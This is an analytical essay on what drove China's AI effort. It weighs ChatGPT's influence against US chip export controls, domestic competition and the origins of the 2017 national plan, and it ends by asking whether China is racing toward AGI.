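Even so, these were serious projects. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, note that Ernie 3.0 Titan achieved state-of-the-art scores on 60 language tasks. Huawei trained PanGu-Alpha on processors of its own design, though a Taiwanese company manufactured them. And some builders had large aims. Alibaba declared in June 2021 that it wanted M6 to become the world's leading AGI model. A national laboratory under Baidu's leadership had announced in 2017 that it would build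 a research platform for "general AI". (The Chinese term, as Hannas and colleagues explain, means broadly capable AI and need not imply a match for human beings.)

### The search for Chinese AGI research

In a 2023 study for CSET, four researchers, including Hannas and Chang, examined whether Chinese scientists who talked about AGI were also doing research toward it. They listed a dozen fields that might contribute to AGI, such as reasoning, memory, planning, robotics and learning from a few examples. They then searched large databases of academic papers for work in these fields from 2018 to 2022, using Chinese and English terms.

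The first searches produced about 500 papers. The team picked the most promising third, based on an expert's opinion, citations, downloads, funding and the journal's standing, then looked for more work by the same authors. They also searched conference proceedings, funding codes and the websites of Chinese institutes. After several rounds of filtering, they had 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors.

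The papers covered all twelve fields, and another 61 discussed AGI in general. The ten most prolific authors included Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun, the head of the academy that built WuDao. Only 66 papers listed an American affiliation, and CSET concluded that foreign contributions supported this research but did not drive it. CSET also attributes 70 per cent of the papers to five Beijing institutions. The true share is probably lower, because CSET added up the institutions' totals and one paper can count towards two of them.

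CSET's conclusion that the Chinese effort was "genuine" seems right. But the team searched for AGI-related papers and kept those that fitted, so we can't tell from the 850 papers how important such work was within Chinese AI. It was probably a small part of the field. The researchers discarded thousands of papers on subjects like self-driving cars, drones and "safe cities", and came across an unusually large number on recognising faces, gaits and emotions. They did not compare China with the United States or measure growth from year to year.

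The study is also hard to use as evidence about ChatGPT, because CSET was mainly interested in efforts to model human cognition and large language models were "not a specific focus". A scientist who spent 2021 designing circuits that imitate neurons was working towards general AI by CSET's definition, but that scientist's papers are poor evidence that China was about to build a chatbot.

### Why none of these models became a ChatGPT

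*Chinese tech giants forge a different path in AI chatbot frenzy* (He, 2023) reported that in February 2023 Wang Jinqiao, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, named five Chinese equivalents of GPT-3 and called ChatGPT "less a scientific breakthrough and more a triumph in engineering". Wang's own institute had built one of the five, so he had some reason to play down the difference. But he admitted that China lagged, and industry experts put the gap at around two years.

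Training models to follow instructions mattered a great deal. A model like GPT-3 has learned only to continue a piece of text, and it often fails to do what the user wants. OpenAI spent much of 2021 and 2022 training its models on examples written by people and on people's ratings of different answers, until the models followed instructions reliably. GLM-130B, perhaps the best open Chinese model of 2022, had not been trained this way. After ChatGPT showed what this training could do, Zhipu tuned GLM for conversation and was testing a chatbot by March 2023. The chatbot was weaker than ChatGPT, but the speed of the work suggests that Zhipu had been held back more by the lack of a reason to do it than by a lack of ability.

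Chinese AI companies also tended to sell to other businesses. Liu Qingfeng, the founder of the speech-technology company iFlytek, told He that a general service like ChatGPT needs an "astonishing" amount of money, and that Chinese companies were better off using their knowledge of particular industries. Politics probably also discouraged companies from releasing a public chatbot that could say anything. From 2020 to 2022 regulators fined and investigated the big internet companies, and the CAC's algorithm rules required them to promote "positive energy", according to the Carnegie Endowment. But ByteDance's chief executive blamed the company's slow start on its own inattention, not on the regulator.

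Like Chinese companies, Google had capable language models in 2022 but had not released a general chatbot. The lack of a Chinese ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that Chinese companies had neglected the field. It does show that companies can take a long time to turn good research into a product.

### Whether the money would have followed

Early research alone does not show that China was already on this course, because the disputed change in 2023 was a rush of money, founders and engineers. Little evidence from before ChatGPT suggests that such a rush was coming. The number of new Chinese models per year had stopped growing, the big internet companies were cutting back on long-term research, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, recalled that capital was scarce.

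The twelve institutions with the most papers in CSET's collection are all universities or research institutes. Professors would have kept publishing without ChatGPT. But the big spenders of 2023 were internet companies and private investors who wanted customers, and papers on machine reasoning were not evidence that those customers existed.

A defender of the continuity view could reply that the state can create such a rush by itself, citing 2017, when China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose to 48 per cent, from 11 per cent in 2016, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But a few very large deals may explain much of that rise. ABI Research counted nearly $5 billion of Chinese venture funding for AI in 2017 from 19 investments, while American start-ups raised $4.4 billion from 155, according to Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019).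 The plan also came out halfway through the year, so some of these deals must have come before it.

A better reply is that the state was already putting resources into general AI by name. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020. In November 2021 the city announced a General AI Innovation Park, due for completion in 2024. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the institute became the host of China's only national key laboratory for general AI. This work would almost certainly have continued anyway. But the institute's director, Zhu Songchun, had long argued that a machine should learn from very little data, as a crow does, instead of repeating vast amounts of it like a parrot. The institute was seriously pursuing AGI, but by an approach close to the opposite of ChatGPT's.

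Chinese laboratories would have kept building language models without ChatGPT, and they could move fast in 2023 because they had already built several. But evidence from before November 2022 suggests that mass investment in those models within a year or two would have been unlikely without some demonstration of public demand.

### A commitment to a different kind of AI

The change in China's AI effort may be better described as a redirection than as a surge or plain continuity. China's leaders committed themselves to AI in 2017. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they then thought of it mainly as computer vision for surveillance, speech recognition and industrial automation, and did not yet see the potential of generative models. The commitment succeeded in these fields, and by the early 2020s the Chinese companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world market for facial recognition.

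The programmes under the 2017 plan leaned the same way. Jeffrey Ding reports that an action plan issued by the industry ministry in December 2017 set benchmarks for smart cars and service robots. The science ministry focused mainly on consumer products, self-driving, medicine and conversational AI for connected devices, according to Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020). Georg Stieler, a consultant who worked in China, said in 2019 that he saw few uses of AI there besides face and voice recognition.

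So China could have been fully committed to AI from 2017, and ChatGPT could still have changed the aims of that commitment after 2022. Yang's recollection that engineers abandoned "traditional AI" in the spring of 2023 fits this explanation well.

Some resources are easier to redirect than others, however. An engineer who knows computer vision can learn to train language models in a few months. A state venture fund can choose a different start-up, and a data centre full of Nvidia chips can do either kind of work. But a police department can't easily spend its camera budget on a chatbot, and the chips inside cameras can't be used to train one. So the pool of resources that companies could redirect was much smaller than China's whole AI effort. If spending on language models grew by more than that pool could supply, some of the money must have been new.

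### AlphaGo and the origins of the 2017 plan

The 2017 plan is the continuity view's best evidence that China chose its own course, but many people attribute the plan to the victories of DeepMind's program AlphaGo at Go, a board game that originated in China. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, in China, where live video of the match was blocked at the last minute. The State Council published the plan two months later.

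Two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI told the New York Times that Lee's defeat had a profound effect on Chinese politicians. They compared it to Sputnik, the 1957 Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into spending heavily on science. AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*, Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI* and Jeffrey Ding's report all repeat this account, which can make it look better supported than it is, since all three trace back to the same Times article.

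The investor Kai-Fu Lee also wrote of a "Sputnik Moment", in a book passage that the Asia Society published. But he was describing the mood in Zhongguancun, the Beijing technology district where his venture fund had its office, not the mood of the government.

The other suggested trigger is a set of three reports on AI that Barack Obama's White House published in late 2016. Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese defence technology, said that they received more attention in China than in the United States, and looked like a sign that Washington was about to launch a major national AI strategy. Jeffrey Ding found that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu rose sharply after the Go match and again after the reports. These searches show that the public was interested, but not that the State Council was. The wording of the plan fits this explanation better than it fits AlphaGo. Its opening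 pages give other countries' AI strategies as a reason to raise AI to the national level, and don't mention AlphaGo. However, the State Council would be unlikely to admit that a board game had influenced its economic planning.

The dates help to separate these explanations.

- July 2015: The State Council issues its "Internet Plus" directive on bringing the internet into industry.
- March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol.
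- May 2016: Four agencies publish a three-year AI plan.
- July 2016: The government announces 15 scientific "megaprojects" for 2030, none of them for AI.
- 26 August 2016: Tan Tieniu, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, publicly suggests a long-term national AI plan.
- 1 September 2016: An expert committee meets to plan "Artificial Intelligence 2.0".
- October and December 2016: The White House publishes its reports.
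- February 2017: The government adds AI 2.0 as a sixteenth megaproject.
- May 2017: AlphaGo beats Ke Jie.
- July 2017: The State Council publishes the plan.

The September meeting is the most useful of these because it shows that drafting had begun by 1 September 2016, before the first of the White House reports and eight months before Ke Jie lost. A notice from Fudan University, *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), records that the science ministry had commissioned the Chinese Academy of Engineering to draw up a strategy for leadership in AI by 2030, based on an idea that the national leadership had approved. The experts proposed to work on big data, swarm intelligence, hybrid human-machine systems and autonomous machines, all of which ended up in the 2017 plan. The White House reports and Ke Jie's loss may have changed the plan or sped it up, but they can't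 have started it.

Lee Sedol's defeat could have had an influence, since it came less than six months before the meeting and AI was still missing from the list of megaprojects in July. Tan's speech, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2016) reported, suggests that as late as August a senior scientist thought it was still necessary to argue for a plan, unless Tan already knew that one was coming and wanted to support it.

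The evidence against AlphaGo as the cause of China's AI plans predates the match. CSET's translation of the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* shows that the agencies wrote this May 2016 plan to carry out the previous year's Internet Plus directive, which came out eight months before the match. A 2020 paper, several of whose authors had worked on the national plan, even gives the national plan's dates as 2015–2030, though this may only reflect planners' habit of counting from the start of a period.

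In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), Pan Yunhe, the engineer who later headed the plan's advisory committee, mentions the shock of AlphaGo but attributes the new stage of AI mainly to mobile phones, sensors, big data and the needs of cities, hospitals and factories. Pan also thought it unlikely that machines would surpass general human intelligence in the next 60 years. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, written with Triolo and colleagues, Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, similarly describes the plan as "not a moonshot" but a product of China's long tradition of central planning.

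Most likely, AlphaGo made AI a higher priority for the government and brought the plan forward, while the plan's contents came from proposals that Chinese scientists and ministries already had. China funded cameras, cars and robots rather than large-scale work on Go programs. ChatGPT had a more specific effect on Chinese companies, many of which set out to build similar chatbots.

If AlphaGo did bring the plan forward, the continuity view is somewhat weaker, because China's course in November 2022 was already partly a result of a visible foreign advance. It is hard to say how much AlphaGo mattered. Pan and his colleagues would surely have asked for a national AI strategy anyway, but nobody knows how quickly the leadership would have agreed without the match.

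## The view that chip controls and pressures at home mattered more

On 7 October 2022, 54 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the United States began to require licences for selling its best AI chips to China. Some observers think these controls changed Chinese AI more than any American model did, because a company can ignore a rival's chatbot but has to respond when it loses its chip supplier. They add that a slowing economy and fierce competition among Chinese companies would have changed the industry anyway.

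### What the United States restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export controls and has revised them almost every year. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* lists the main rules up to early 2025, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the latest one.

| Date | What BIS did |
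|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, and for advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Changed the performance limits, which ruled out the H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down for China |
| December 2024 | Restricted more chipmaking tools and many more Chinese companies in the chip supply chain |
| January 2025 | Issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce |
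| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China |
| January 2026 | Stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access to chips in other countries |

Much of this was an effort to close gaps, which BIS gave as a reason for the 2023 revision, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, reported that BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed licences since November 2023. The reminder suggests that some exporters had thought otherwise. BIS also loosened some controls. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it agreed to consider sales of the H200 and weaker chips case by case.

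The November 2026 rule covers renting, which could let a Chinese company use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, without importing any. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies headquartered in China with computing above 12 million on the US government's scale of processing performance, or roughly 750 H100s. Closely linked data centres count as one. Those already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also extends the licence requirement to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS suspects that some go on to China.

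Dates alone can't separate the effects of the first controls from those of ChatGPT. How companies spent their money is more informative. Controls give a company reasons to hoard chips, buy Chinese ones and write more efficient software, but only ChatGPT gives it a reason to build a chatbot. Building one is also a reason to buy chips, though not to prefer Huawei's to Nvidia's. The later controls provide more dates on which to look for a reaction.

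### More effort, less computing

Chip controls can increase China's effort and still leave it with worse results. Suppose a company planned to spend 12 billion yuan on AI, all of it on computing, but spent 16 billion instead. If controls doubled the price of computing, the 16 billion yuan would buy only what 8 billion would have bought before. The company would have spent a third more than it planned and got a third less computing. A weak Chinese model therefore doesn't show that the effort behind it was small.

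Chinese chips are the clearest case for this view. MERICS reports that the state announced a third phase of its semiconductor fund in 2024, worth 340 billion yuan. That is two-thirds more than the second phase, but the second was almost half as large again as the first, and the same growth rate would have produced about 300 billion. The controls may explain the modest difference. American restrictions had begun to push China towards its own chips well before October 2022. They cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese manufacturer after 2019, and in 2022 Huawei redesigned its main AI chip so that the Chinese company SMIC could make it.

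The results were disappointing for several years. On paper, Huawei's redesigned chip roughly matched Nvidia's older A100, but Huawei's chips crashed often and their software was hard to use. In 2024 Nvidia sold more than a million H20s in China, while Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips, even though they were cheaper. Chinese companies evidently preferred American chips when they could get them.

It is harder to say how far the controls explain China's progress in efficient training. UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* argues that DeepSeek had to find cheaper methods because it couldn't buy enough chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said something similar in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The company wanted stronger models from "limited resources", so it redesigned the part of the model that keeps track of earlier text, cutting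 memory use to 5 to 13 per cent of the usual amount. But the idea reportedly came from a young researcher's personal interest, and any company would like its models to be cheaper to run. Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing as the world's best for the same result. He attributed half of this gap to weaker model design and training, and half to less efficient use of data. Chinese developers would have had to close that gap even with unlimited chips.

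Controls also give Chinese developers a reason to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No American company can switch off a model that a Chinese factory runs on its own machines. A developer short of chips can also leave serving users to other companies. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many Chinese cloud companies offered it, though a test of 18 platforms that February found slow and incomplete answers. Liang's reasons for openness had little to do with chips. He said in 2024 that openness attracted good researchers and earned respect, and that secrecy gave only a temporary advantage. Chinese developers also had an American example in Meta's open Llama models, and several borrowed their design.

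### Copying of AI code after American restrictions

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, tried to measure the link between controls and openness. They counted "forks", or copies of projects, on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in the five weeks before and after four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared Chinese activity with American activity, and language-model projects with other projects, to avoid mistaking a worldwide rise in programming for a Chinese reaction.

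Around these events, Chinese forks rose by an average of 0.143 per language-model project per week, and American forks by 0.012. The difference is about one extra fork a week for every eight projects. The difference was largest around the controls that directly limited access to chips. Jin and colleagues are right to say only that the pattern is "consistent with" a reaction to American policy.

One problem is that the paper infers each programmer's country from the time of day, counting every fork before 6 p.m. as Chinese and every later one as American. If the times are in universal time, which GitHub's public archive uses, the "Chinese" hours include the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. If programmers in those places behaved like Americans, the true Chinese reaction was larger than the paper reports. But a burst of interest in Europe would also have been counted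 as Chinese.

Other events fell within the five-week windows. DeepSeek released its V3 model in the same month as the December 2024 controls, so programmers had a good reason to copy AI code regardless of the controls. The October 2022 window has less of this problem because it closed on 11 November, before ChatGPT appeared. But hardly anyone can have run short of chips within five weeks, so any reaction must have been to the news of the controls. Forking code also takes almost no work, so it is weak evidence of a larger national effort.

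Jin and colleagues also found that, relative to Americans, Chinese researchers wrote more papers on saving computing power after October 2022, including work on shrinking models and running them on phones. But they compared the number of papers, not the share, so the overall growth of Chinese AI research could explain the result even if its emphasis didn't change. Chinese programmers used both American and Chinese open models heavily, so what American companies chose to share still mattered to them.

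### DeepSeek before and after the controls

DeepSeek is the best test case, because people cite it both as proof that the controls failed and as proof that they forced China to innovate. Liang studied AI at Zhejiang University and in 2015 founded DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, which uses computers to pick its investments. By 2021 it managed 100 billion yuan. 暗涌Waves reported that High-Flyer built a supercomputer with 1,100 chips for about 200 million yuan, then spent 1 billion yuan on another with about 10,000 A100s. Fortune quotes a business partner as saying "We didn't take him seriously" when Liang talked of a 10,000-chip cluster for training his own models.

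Liang began buying these chips in bulk in 2021, so neither the controls nor ChatGPT can have been the reason. The purchases fit the view that China was already on this course, but an American model still influenced them. Liang said that OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 had made it clear that AI would need a lot of computing. He said his own excitement began with AlexNet, a program that did unusually well at recognising images in 2012. He also said that his main motive for building up the stock was "curiosity", and that investing alone would have needed only a few chips.

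DeepSeek's founding looks more like a response to ChatGPT than to chip controls or pressures at home. Liang said that hiring began at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular, and High-Flyer set DeepSeek up as a separate company on 17 July 2023. Liang wanted to reproduce GPT-4, study its "mysteries" and then pursue AGI. In May 2023 he complained that venture capitalists wanted quick returns, but he did not need their money because High-Flyer could fund the work. The chip controls may even have helped DeepSeek. By one count, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 AI chips, and the controls made it harder for others to catch up.

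By July 2024 the controls were limiting what DeepSeek could do. Liang said that it had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is good evidence of the limits, but not that DeepSeek exists because of the controls. DeepSeek says that it trained R1, its answer to OpenAI's o1, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Outsiders suspect that it had many more chips. In either case, R1 shows what a Chinese company could do with American hardware, but is little evidence of how it would have managed without any.

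Liang also said that ChatGPT's release had discouraged Chinese investors and large technology companies, which decided that the gap was too big and concentrated on applications. This seems to contradict Yang Zhilin, who recalled that ChatGPT had persuaded investors to fund Moonshot. They could both be right if investors were willing to fund Chinese versions of ChatGPT but not open-ended research. If so, seeing American progress led to more Chinese work on language models but made much of it less ambitious.

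By 2026, the controls had a more visible effect on DeepSeek's purchases. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes leaked minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors that began circulating in late July. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its newer Ascend 950 chips. Liang said that DeepSeek needed them less than its larger competitors did, because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that it bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese chip industry. He described ending the American "chokehold" on hardware as a historic mission. Liang may have exaggerated to attract investment, but the remark about noncompliant chips risked bad publicity. DeepSeek had also begun to take outside money, raising about $7 billion in May 2026. Liang still described AGI as the main goal, as he had in 2023, so the controls seem to have changed only how he pursued it.

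### Competition at home

In May 2024 DeepSeek also set off a price war. It had just released V2, the model with the memory-saving design, and charged about a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's price per token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than an English word. Other Chinese companies quickly cut their prices too (KrASIA, *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*; Lim, 2024, *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*).

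| Date in May 2024 | Company and model | Yuan per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the month | DeepSeek V2 | 1 |
| 15 May | ByteDance, Doubao Pro | 0.8 |
| 21 May | Alibaba, Qwen-Long | 0.5, down from 20 |
| 21 May, hours later | Baidu, two lighter Ernie models | Free to businesses |
| 22 May | iFlytek, Spark | 21 |

DeepSeek had set its price slightly above its costs, and Liang said he was surprised that larger companies, whose costs were much higher, matched it at a loss. But Lim points out that such price wars are common in China. Alibaba, Tencent and JD.com were already fighting one over cloud computing, and carmakers had been cutting prices since October 2022.

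The price war shows that Chinese AI companies can react to one another within days. It also offers another reason for their interest in efficiency, since a company that sells its model for almost nothing has to run it cheaply. However, it doesn't explain why so many companies had language models to sell in May 2024. The companies had built most of those models during the rush that followed ChatGPT.

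The weak economy is a poor explanation for a surge of investment, because by itself it should have reduced the money available. MERICS reports that American venture investment in China fell from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.3 billion in 2022, and that China's whole venture capital market has been shrinking since 2021. Yet Chinese AI companies raised $7.3 billion in 2024. Investors with few other promising places to put their money may have moved it into AI. Slow growth probably also made officials more willing to relax their AI rules. But ChatGPT, unlike these pressures, explains why investors and officials chose language models in particular.

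### OpenAI's withdrawal of access

OpenAI's 2024 decision to cut off Chinese developers should help to separate the effect of losing access to American AI from the effect of seeing it advance. People in China lost access to OpenAI's models but could still see what they did. In late June, OpenAI warned developers that it would block API access from unsupported countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, starting on 9 July, Caixin Global reported. OpenAI gave no specific reason. No government had ordered the move, according to GZERO Media, but an industry insider told the South China Morning Post that it was in effect another American restriction.

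Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* reports that almost ten Chinese developers offered to help OpenAI's customers switch. Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* reports that Zhipu gave these customers 150 million free tokens and that Baidu called its offer the "hometown cloud". Lu compares the episode to Google's withdrawal of its search engine from China in 2010, after which Baidu's market share rose from under 60 per cent to over 70 per cent.

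But the cut-off was far from complete. Chinese businesses could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft published instructions for switching to it the same day many developers heard the news. Others could route their requests through foreign servers. Lu doubts that Chinese models were good enough to replace OpenAI's immediately, since developers had put up with unreliable connections and extra fees to use the American ones. The cut-off probably moved some customers to Chinese suppliers and increased those suppliers' revenue, but it is not evidence that anyone trained larger models as a result.

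### The controls as a reaction to AI

People who think visible American progress mattered most can reply that it also helped cause the controls. The Cairo Review traces the controls to a belief, common among AI safety researchers by 2018, that governments could manage AI by managing access to computing power. American officials came to combine this belief with a fear that China might reach AGI first. On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that American leadership in technologies including AI and advanced computing was essential to national security. The first controls followed three weeks later.

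The Cairo Review essay opposes the controls, and it shows where the ideas came from more clearly than why officials acted that October. Officials also worried about supercomputers that could model weapons. ChatGPT came out after the October rule, so it can't have caused it, though GPT-3 and similar models may have contributed. The connection is much clearer in later rules, such as the November rule on remote access, which BIS (2026) announced as a measure to protect "American Super Intelligence Technology".

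If the reply is right, American progress can also affect China indirectly, when officials in Washington see it and restrict chips, and Chinese companies react to the restrictions. A lab that told the US government about a discovery but kept it from the public could therefore still set off a Chinese response.

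## The view that China is not racing to AGI but could be provoked into it

Some China specialists think Chinese leaders want AI chiefly for factories, hospitals and government offices, and have no crash programme to build AGI. In their view, American companies are mostly racing one another, though American executives and officials often talk as if China were racing them. OpenAI, for example, has warned Washington that "America loses" unless AI companies get help such as access to copyrighted data. Some of these specialists also fear that a conspicuous enough American push for AGI would persuade China to start a crash programme.

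One can accept half of this view and reject the other half. Chinese leaders may have little interest in AGI and remain uninterested whatever the United States does. Or they may already be racing, in which case American announcements could speed up the race but not start it.

Whether China is racing also depends on what counts as racing. ChinaTalk, which published a written debate on the question in early 2025, asked whether people in China expect AI to surpass humans at nearly all mental work within years rather than decades, a belief that would justify enormous investment. Leading American laboratories hold that belief. A government can fund AGI research for a long time without holding it, much as governments have funded fusion research since the 1950s.

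### Adoption before AGI

In September 2025, The Wire China published *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke. They argue that most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close and regard today's models as a promising step that will probably not be enough. They also say that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target. The leaders wanted AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports, so they put their effort into AI Plus, the adoption campaign. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw "no signs" of a major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project for AGI. Their claim about the advisers is harder to check than the one about national targets, which are public.

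Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese companies as competing mainly to make models cheaper to run, get people to use them and put them into physical products. Alibaba, for example, can halve the memory a model needs by storing its numbers less precisely. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone with an assistant that operates other apps by itself. Meanwhile, four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for this year. Brookings acknowledges that the Chinese companies have little choice, because they can't buy enough chips to compete on size. Their current priorities are therefore weak evidence of what they would do if they could buy enough chips.

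After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports of it to protect Chinese chipmakers. This is evidence against urgency, because a government that expected AGI in two or three years would presumably take every good chip it could get. It is not evidence against ambition, since a government that expected a contest lasting decades might well refuse the chips and build up its own industry.

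In ChinaTalk's debate, a Believer thinks China is racing to AGI and a Skeptic doubts it. The Skeptic emphasizes the difference in budgets.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by large companies | Alibaba: $17.5 billion a year for three years | Amazon: $77.8 billion in 2024; Microsoft: $75.6 billion |
| Largest single programme | Bank of China: $28 billion a year for the whole AI industry | Stargate: $100 billion a year intended, for computing |
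| Backing for one start-up | Alibaba in Moonshot: $1 billion | Microsoft in OpenAI: $14 billion |

The Believer replies that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips, as American companies do, if export controls did not stop them. The Skeptic points out that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but that their owners spread them over many small data centres and left many underused. This point is fair but weaker than it looks, because many of those chips were Nvidia's H20s, which have a small fraction of the H100's power for training, and they belonged to competing companies. DeepSeek, for example, was limited by a shortage of chips rather than money.

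Some of the Skeptic's figures also quickly became outdated. In early 2025 no major Chinese start-up except perhaps DeepSeek was worth more than $3.3 billion, but Moonshot alone reached about fifteen times that in 2026.

### The case that China is already racing

Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) that adoption and AGI are halves of one Chinese strategy, and that people who contrast them have misunderstood Chinese planning. He says adoption brings in money and public support, while research on the most advanced models gives China a general intelligence that no foreign country controls. If he is right, the government's enthusiasm for AI Plus is not evidence that it has lost interest in AGI.

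Johnson also lists a good deal of activity labelled AGI. Anhui province adopted a three-year AGI plan in 2023 and held a competition that drew more than 300 teams, some of which could win subsidies worth millions of dollars. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025, Shanghai invited proposals in five AGI subfields, including brain-inspired intelligence and robots. But the competitions were for "innovation application", which sounds more like a search for useful products than an attempt to overtake OpenAI.

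Researchers at CSET reached a conclusion similar to Johnson's. They were replying to praise for China's focus on applications from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre. The researchers agreed that China was ahead in spreading AI through society, but said it had "by no means de-emphasized" AGI. They said the state was backing several routes to it at once, including large language models, brain-inspired designs and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world.

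The most detailed example is in *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), which says that the two countries "are in a race" to build AGI. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform that would put AI into local industry and serve as a basis for AGI. The next year, Peking University opened an institute there to build a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people in which officials could try out policies. The scientists involved expect an AI that learns from the whole life of a city to become more general. In January 2025 China's main science foundation included such simulations in its funding guide for AGI research.

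The Chinese state does fund AGI research under that name, but the amounts look modest. Wuhan's AI computing centre, which hosts the Institute of Automation's large model, had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. If the centre counts operations as Nvidia does, that is about 400 H100s. The city expected to have 75 times as much computing capacity in 2025, but spread across many centres, whose users include aerospace companies and gene-sequencing laboratories.

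Johnson also concludes that China's pursuit of AGI is "not a quixotic moonshot", and the Wire China essay found no moonshot either. Both describe a government that funds some AGI research but pushes AI adoption much harder, so they agree on more than their titles suggest. By ChinaTalk's standard, China is pursuing AGI but not racing to it, unless its leaders privately expect AGI much sooner than their spending implies.

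### The Chinese term for AGI

Official documents may not settle what China's leaders expect, because the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能, literally "general-use artificial intelligence"), covers both versatile systems like ChatGPT and a machine as capable as a person. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Johnson, ChinaTalk and Qian, 2026) cites passages from these documents.

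| Date | Source | Wording in translation | Uses the term for AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council AI plan | "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" | Yes, in a long list of research topics |
| October 2018 | Xi to the Politburo | Scientists should enter the "uncharted zones" of AI | No |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting | "development of artificial general intelligence" | Yes |
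| May 2023 | Beijing city measures | "exploring new paths toward AGI" | Yes |
| April 2025 | Xi to the Politburo | "win the advantage" in AI | No |
| June 2025 | Industry ministry meeting | "general large models" | No |
| August 2025 | AI Plus plan | "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" | Not in the passages Johnson quotes |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan | "explore pathways toward the development of" AGI | Yes |

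China's top leaders first used the term AGI in a Politburo statement in April 2023. ChatGPT had been released five months earlier, so they may only have meant systems like it. A later article in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, supports this reading. It referred to the meeting, contrasted general-purpose AI with AI built for one task, and said the general kind was still in its "early stages". When the industry ministry then invited bids for AGI projects, it asked for data centres with 1,024 processors by 2025 and grouped AGI with humanoid robots and the metaverse.

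The Believer has a better quotation from Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. In February 2025, he wrote in People's Daily that the world was moving "from weak AI to strong AI". By "strong AI" he probably meant more than a versatile chatbot. But Gao runs a state laboratory that would benefit if the leadership agreed, and his article does not show that the government has adopted his view.

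Johnson's argument relies heavily on passages that do not mention AGI. Johnson says Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed" an ambition to build it, and calls the 2025 speech a "tacit endorsement". Xi may well have had AGI in mind, but a leader who wanted better chips, software and factory robots could have used the same words. Johnson also treats the industry ministry's plans for "general large models" as proof that AGI had entered industrial policy. That is hard to accept, because the 2026 five-year plan lists general-purpose large models and AGI separately.

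Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reads the same sentence differently. Qian argues that if the planners distinguish AGI from large models, then by 2026 they must mean something more ambitious by it, so we can no longer assume that they want only versatile software. This seems right. But Qian also calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and the planners did choose the verb "explore" and leave AGI out of the plan's summary.

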